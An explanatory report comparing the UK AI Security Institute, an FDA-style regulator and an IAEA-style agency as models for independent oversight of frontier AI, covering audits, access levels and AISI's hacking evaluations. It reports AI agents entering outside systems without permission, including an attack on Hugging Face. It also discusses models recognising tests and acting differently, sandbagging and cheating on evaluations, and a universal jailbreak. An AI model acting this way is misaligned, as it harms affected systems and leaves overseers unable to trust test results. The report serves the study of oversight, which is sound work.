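# Independent oversight of AI safety: the UK AI Security Institute, an FDA-style regulator and an IAEA-style agency compared

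## What is independent AI oversight, and which three institutions are proposed for it?

Independent oversight of AI means having AI developers checked by people they do not choose, pay or control. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Frontier models can write software, answer questions about laboratory work and, once their developers connect them to other programs, act as "agents" that carry out long computer tasks with little human direction. Some of these abilities would also help a criminal break into a network or a beginner make a biological weapon. Before a release, and sometimes before training continues, someone therefore has to decide whether the model is safe enough, and in most cases that person still works for the company that built it.

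Proposals for independent oversight of AI usually start from one of three existing institutions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and some people want a regulator with the same power over AI models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep their promises about weapons, and a similar AI agency would inspect computing centres or developers across borders. The three bodies do quite different jobs, although people often debate them as alternatives.

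### How a developer judges its own model

Frontier developers write safety frameworks, in which they commit to certain tests and protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for the form of its reports and Meta's for some of its criteria.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three AI capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI itself decides which risks meet these criteria. In the April 2025 version, it stopped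 tracking political persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate list for further research.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for instance by giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented route to such harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. A High model must have adequate protections (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving dangerous help) before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified what protections would be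 enough.

Every covered model then goes through automated evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Scores set in advance suggest when a model is near a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work by human experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better ways to draw them out. A second report covers the protections. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision.

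OpenAI commits to inviting third parties to test a model if it decides that the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". For GPT-5, released in 2025, it arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception and hacking, among others. It describes such work as a supplement to its own evaluations. Under its framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival. The public can see the announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other two conditions.

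OpenAI used the procedure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests, it could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and set out stronger protections for the release. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the document in August, when it already thought Astra might have reached the threshold.

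All this was more than a formality. According to the same report, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which loses a company money and time. But the people who wrote the threshold also ran the tests, read the results, chose the remedy and decided on the release.

A dispute over one OpenAI team illustrates how little outsiders can see. The Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) first retold the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added the company's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its account. Both sides agree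 that senior staff in existing teams now answer for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, so the dispute is partly about whether to call this disbanding the team. OpenAI added that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. It had not named the responsible executive before the newspaper's report, which matters more for oversight.

Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI dissolved within about two years. In 2025, a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even from the inside it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

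Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes the same weakness at his own company. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on the risks of its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Ball (2026) singles out this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### Five tasks of oversight

"Oversight" covers at least five tasks, and in ordinary life different people often do them.

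The first is measuring risk. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail. Such a laboratory tests whether a kettle catches fire, and the equivalent for an AI model is an evaluation.

Setting standards means deciding what result is good enough. A building code, for example, sets how many exits a cinema needs, and the officials who write it may never visit the cinema. Companies still set much of the standard for frontier models themselves, though some laws now apply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, while keeping its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

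A driving examiner decides whether a learner may drive alone, however confident the learner feels. At OpenAI, the leadership holds the equivalent power to permit or stop.

Verifying compliance means checking a company's claims against evidence, as a hygiene inspector does when comparing the temperature in a restaurant's refrigerator with the log on the door. Anthropic had no such inspector when it announced in November 2026 that it had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The article accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, but the assurance comes from securities law, which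 exists to protect investors.

The last step in oversight is investigating incidents. After an air crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and work out what went wrong, so that other airlines can avoid the same failure. An investigator of an AI incident would similarly need the logs of what the model did, which the developer usually holds.

A body can do the first task well without having any role in the others. In April 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, and after six hours of expert work found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round a model's protections in general. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers, in campaigns OpenAI organised, had confirmed the fix. AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version, and nobody outside OpenAI had the power to delay the release until AISI had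 run them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) calls this "a private company grading its own homework". It objects that the public had only OpenAI's word on whether GPT-5.5 was dangerous, but does not claim that it was.

### The three institutions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly measures the risks of advanced AI. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to that department's ministers. It has over 100 technical staff, some of whom previously held senior positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and calls itself the first state-backed organisation devoted to this purpose. Unlike the other two proposals, it is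 not modelled on an institution from another industry, and its supporters cite the institute itself as their example. Developers let AISI test their models by agreement and, as Transformer stresses, have no obligation to act on what it finds.

The FDA is a US federal agency within the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress sets its powers by law, and the president appoints its head with the Senate's consent. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first give the FDA evidence, and may not sell the drug until the agency judges that evidence sufficient. This is called approval regulation. By contrast, AI developers currently decide for themselves whether to sell a model. The idea of applying approval regulation to software predates ChatGPT. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, argued for a federal agency of this kind and was at least among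 the first detailed proposals.

The IAEA is an international organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It answers to its member states, which govern it through a General Conference and a Board of Governors, and it also reports to the United Nations. Its inspectors account for nuclear material, and visit and monitor sites, to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. This work is called IAEA safeguards. (AI companies use "safeguards" to mean the protections on a model.) The agency does not license power stations, which is the job of national regulators. The best-known proposal to copy it for AI came in 2023 from three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, though others may have drawn the comparison earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their statement, they thought that AI far beyond human ability might arrive within a decade and that existing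 forms of oversight would not be enough for it.

These labels name only each body's main job. The FDA also inspects factories, and the IAEA also writes safety standards. None of the three exists chiefly to investigate accidents, so anyone who wants AI accidents investigated will have to add that job to one of them or look for a fourth model.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's case drew the most attention, but Google, Meta and Anthropic made similar admissions, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the same article, two OpenAI employees had written to executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly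 during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and nothing changed, by this account. OpenAI's spokesman maintains that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

The companies then began to ask for outside checks themselves. In his September essay, Amodei argued for outside evaluators who work inside the developer, and he followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on common safety standards, under which each would have to demonstrate adequate protections before passing the next threshold of ability (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, 2026). Even Lorica, who is wary of new regulation and thinks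 an AI catastrophe unlikely, does not think it is enough for developers to grade their own work. He also doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand the systems, which is the main practical argument for leaving part of the work to private testers.

The oversight that developers have accepted so far does not meet the definition at the start of this section. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and protections on its premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers do give it access to models and free use of them. But the definition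 requires more than financial independence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and OpenAI decided which organisations to admit to the November pilot.

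## What does an overseer need in order to be believed?

An overseer can be free of industry control without giving a sceptical outsider good reason to accept its findings, including reassuring ones. For example, a university group that takes no money from AI companies might test a new chatbot through the public website. If the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, everyone should take that finding seriously. If the group finds nothing and declares the model safe, that means little, because it tested neither the model without its protections nor any stronger version that the company uses internally.

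### Seven conditions

A credible overseer needs a right of access, technical skill, funding that the developers do not control, protected appointments, power to act on its findings, freedom to publish them, and security and accountability of its own. Lacking any one of these usually makes the others less useful.

An overseer needs a right of access because a developer can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. Without that right, even a well-funded overseer has a reason to go easy on one model so that it can test the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for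 outside audits of AI companies.

An overseer without technical skill has to rely on the developer's own tests, so its access and legal powers achieve little. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They think most governments will struggle to hire and keep enough experts, so they favour private auditors under public supervision. But many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies. They propose barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company under audit and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could still answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors.

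Payment can bias an auditor even when nobody pays for a particular verdict, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of the danger of auditors relying on a few large clients. In some other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. AI auditors could find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. Their gifts show how hard it is to find money with no link to the industry, although a gift from an employee is not a payment from the company.

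Protected appointments shield an overseer from pressure by governments as well as companies. If a minister can dismiss the head of an institute over an awkward report, the head has a reason to soften it, even with a secure budget and full access. Fixed terms and dismissal only for misconduct reduce that pressure. They do less about an official who hopes for a job at a developer. That hope is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry's interests.

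Someone must also have the power to act on what the overseer finds. In the case of GPT-5.5, nobody outside OpenAI had that power. The testers do not need it themselves, as long as a body that has it reads their reports.

If an overseer is not free to publish, readers cannot tell a clean report from a censored one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a shortened version to the public. The report would also state what the auditors left out and why, and disclose any refusal of access.

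An overseer that holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves, and a single leak would give every developer a good excuse to refuse access. Auditors can reduce the risk by working in controlled rooms at the company or by dividing sensitive material among themselves. Anthropic and AISI have tried software meant to protect both the tests and the model, but as of January 2026 they had done so only on small systems not in commercial use. Auditors also need oversight. After Enron, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

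### What a tester can learn at each level of access

A tester with "black-box" access can only send the model questions or tasks and read its answers. A dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but a refusal proves much less, because the model may lack the knowledge or its protections may have blocked the answer, and another tester might get past them with a better question. The tester also can't be sure that customers will get the same version with the same settings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because, it argues, the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if a model recognises the test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already argued for more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

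Testing a model without its protections shows whether it is unable to do a task or only refuses to. The developer switches off the filters that block certain questions and answers, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. The tester then sees roughly what a criminal could get by defeating the protections, and can compare this version with the public one to measure how well the protections work. But the result depends on the tester's skill in drawing out what the model can do, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

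The next step is access to the model's weights and internal reasoning. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. A tester who has them can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text may show that a model detected a trap or deliberately underperformed. A developer can share the text without handing over the weights. Even with complete access to one model, an overseer learns nothing about the company's other models or whether its staff followed their own rules.

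To be believed, an overseer needs training records, information about internal use, and interviews with staff. Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. Records of internal use can reveal a more powerful model that employees use but the public has never seen. An auditor can also compare the training the company has declared with its use of compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. A large gap might point to a hidden model. In interviews, staff can tell an auditor what nobody put in an official document. It would have been useful, for example, to interview the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. However, the company keeps the records and could falsify them.

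*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies outside testing by how much access to the model, information about it and time the tester gets, and matches its levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A tester who has the model's weights but only three days may learn less than one who has good documentation and three months.

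### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. In a conversation for the website Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a similar "Volkswagen problem" in AI, which is how to prevent deception in safety tests.

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability whose contact authors work at the ministry that houses AISI, warns that this can make test results wrong in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

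*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. More independence would not have helped, because the evaluator was already independent enough to decline.

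Access to a model's internals might help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models in which researchers trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's activations. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations of all six models therefore contained some information about the difference, although the score guarantees only modest accuracy. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The result is promising, but the researchers knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

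A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise treats detecting a test and changing behaviour as separate questions. An auditor therefore has to measure both, and a test can still be useful when the model notices it.

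### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much a reader can rely on an audit. The levels combine the kinds of access described above with time, staff and checks on the company itself.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some filters off; written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
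| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; all protections removable; samples of training records; incident history; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant decision or employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
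| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper's example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. It acknowledges that its cost figures are loose estimates. Several of its many co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models and would gain from a larger market for audits.

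The most useful part of the scheme is that it specifies what auditors take on trust at each level. At AAL-1 they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2 they gather most of the evidence themselves but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Audits at either level can catch carelessness but would not satisfy someone who suspects the company of lying. Even AAL-3 would not convince a very suspicious reader where the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out, borrows from arms control because its intended uses include agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

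### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their honesty comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's state pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the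 measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

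Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Auditors of these plants reported that 7 per cent exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the rechecks put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

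The new system made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were more likely to report a violation at plants that had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, but the effect was less clear. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator treated most harshly, made the cuts. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where readings were more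 than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just over it. A few very high readings account for part of the average fall. Capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, says that plants in the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28 per cent. That combined figure hides the lack of a clear effect on air pollution in the original result.

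The researchers tested the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks or the higher fee. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude.

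### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had qualifications, certificates and access to the plants, and they still filed false reports. Accreditation alone may therefore not keep AI auditors honest while developers choose them. For the same reason, who pays the auditor is an important detail in legislation, including Anthropic's draft bill. The case for surprise rechecks also applies to AI audits. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of an ordinary audit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment that day, much as a model might behave differently in a test it recognises.

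Other parts of the design would be harder to copy. A rechecker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same method, but two honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model's hacking ability because one is better at getting the model to show it. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team, they might stick to standard tests and stop looking for new dangers. A bonus for finding serious problems that the other team missed might suit AI better, but the experiment did not test one.

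Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and those that can need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this one. They also note that auditors may care more about their reputation in a market with few firms, but say recent American experience shows that reputation is not enough without regulation.

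In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down, and the plants that cut their pollution were the ones most likely to face that penalty. Better AI audits might therefore produce more accurate reports without changing developers' behaviour, unless someone with power over the developers acts on those reports.

The largest difference may be that an audit firm in Gujarat needed the plant's money, whereas METR needs developers' models and internal information. METR takes no money from developers for its risk assessments, so a central fund would not remove its dependence on them, but a legal right of access would.

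## What does the UK AI Security Institute test, and what has it found?

AISI, like METR, needs developers' consent to test their models, but it has a government budget and can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Its record therefore shows how much a state body can learn about frontier models without any power over the companies that build them.

### From a taskforce to an institute

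AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government had little AI expertise. When AISI's chair arrived in June 2023, he found only one AI researcher in the responsible department, according to the institute's progress report (AI Security Institute, 2024).

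The government put £100 million into a taskforce, and on 26 October 2023 Sunak announced that it would set up an AI safety institute. He argued that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, and that Britain should understand the technology before writing laws for it (Computer Weekly, *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A week later he presented the institute to other governments at a summit at Bletchley Park.

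The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covered both safety and security. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists study whether AI could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could escape human control. He said they do not study freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. AISI continued to work on social effects after the name change, and *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of persuasion and of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

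AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is about $80 million, judging by a comparison in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The report puts the budget of the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI), at about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's. The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a technology trade association that had asked for more AISI funding. *Budget Bytes* does not state how many years the money covers, so the effect on AISI's annual budget is unclear.

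### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a voluntary access agreement. A developer may let AISI test a model before release, and may also let it switch off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

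*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, explains how the institute chooses and designs its tests. AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It admits that this could miss a dangerous model. At the time, it tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they could act without supervision, how they might affect society, and how strong their protections were.

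Staff then work out how an ability could lead to harm and design the test to match. If the worry is that a beginner could use the model to commit a crime, the test should use questions a beginner would ask, which AISI may copy from recordings of real beginners. A model's score on one skill may also be a poor guide to its other skills. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area did not rule out dangerous abilities in the others.

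AISI starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two trying to draw out more of it by hand. The most serious cases get several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes a trial that compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the later work may never happen, which AISI lists as an open problem.

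Many hacking tests use a format called "capture the flag". Staff hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds it. They run the test with Inspect, AISI's free, open-source software, which connects the model to the tools it needs, handles errors and scores the result. A second model marks written answers using a guide written by experts, and AISI checks its marks against those of human experts. Staff adjust their instructions and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, because otherwise the adjustments might only help with the tasks in the test. In June 2026, AISI also published a playbook to help other organisations build similar systems.

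To interpret a model's scores, AISI needs to know how hard the tasks are for people. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main hacking test set and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

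AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can use them to fix the model's protections. AISI also decides what to publish. In its first months, it planned to keep detailed results and methods secret to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, according to techUK (2024). It has since published scores, numbers of attempts and known weaknesses for many of its hacking tests.

### Hacking ability

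AISI's clearest finding is that frontier models have become much better at hacking. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a gap too small to show that either model was better.

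These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

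In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's May count, up from 2 of 10 in its first report.

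The simulations were easier than many real targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, but does not claim to know how it would do against well-defended ones. Scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

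AISI also tracks how fast time horizons grow. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80 per cent horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is removed. But only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, few experts have worked through them, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI can no longer tell from this set how far those models' abilities extend.

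In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can remove the protections from an open-weight model, so protections on closed models may keep a given hacking ability from criminals for only a few months.

### What ten attempts can show

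Ten attempts leave a model's true success rate very uncertain. If it succeeds three times, the observed rate is 30 per cent, but a much weaker or stronger model could have got the same result by luck. A model with a true rate of 6.7 per cent would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely. These two rates are the limits of the "95 per cent exact interval", which therefore runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

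| Model, with date of AISI's report | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 95 per cent exact interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved, because the older one never finished it.

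A single success is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its ability. Showing that a model will not do something is much harder. If it misbehaves in 1 run in 100, a tester has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 10 runs, and about a 5 per cent chance in 300. If customers used the same model a million times, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. More runs do not help if the model behaves differently in tests, and AISI has evidence that models can learn a lot about their test environment. In April 2026 it reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

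Cheating can also distort scores, because a model may find a shortcut that has little to do with the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In 2024 it thought the science was too immature for a test to certify a model as safe, and its later results don't remove that objection.

### Protections and persuasion

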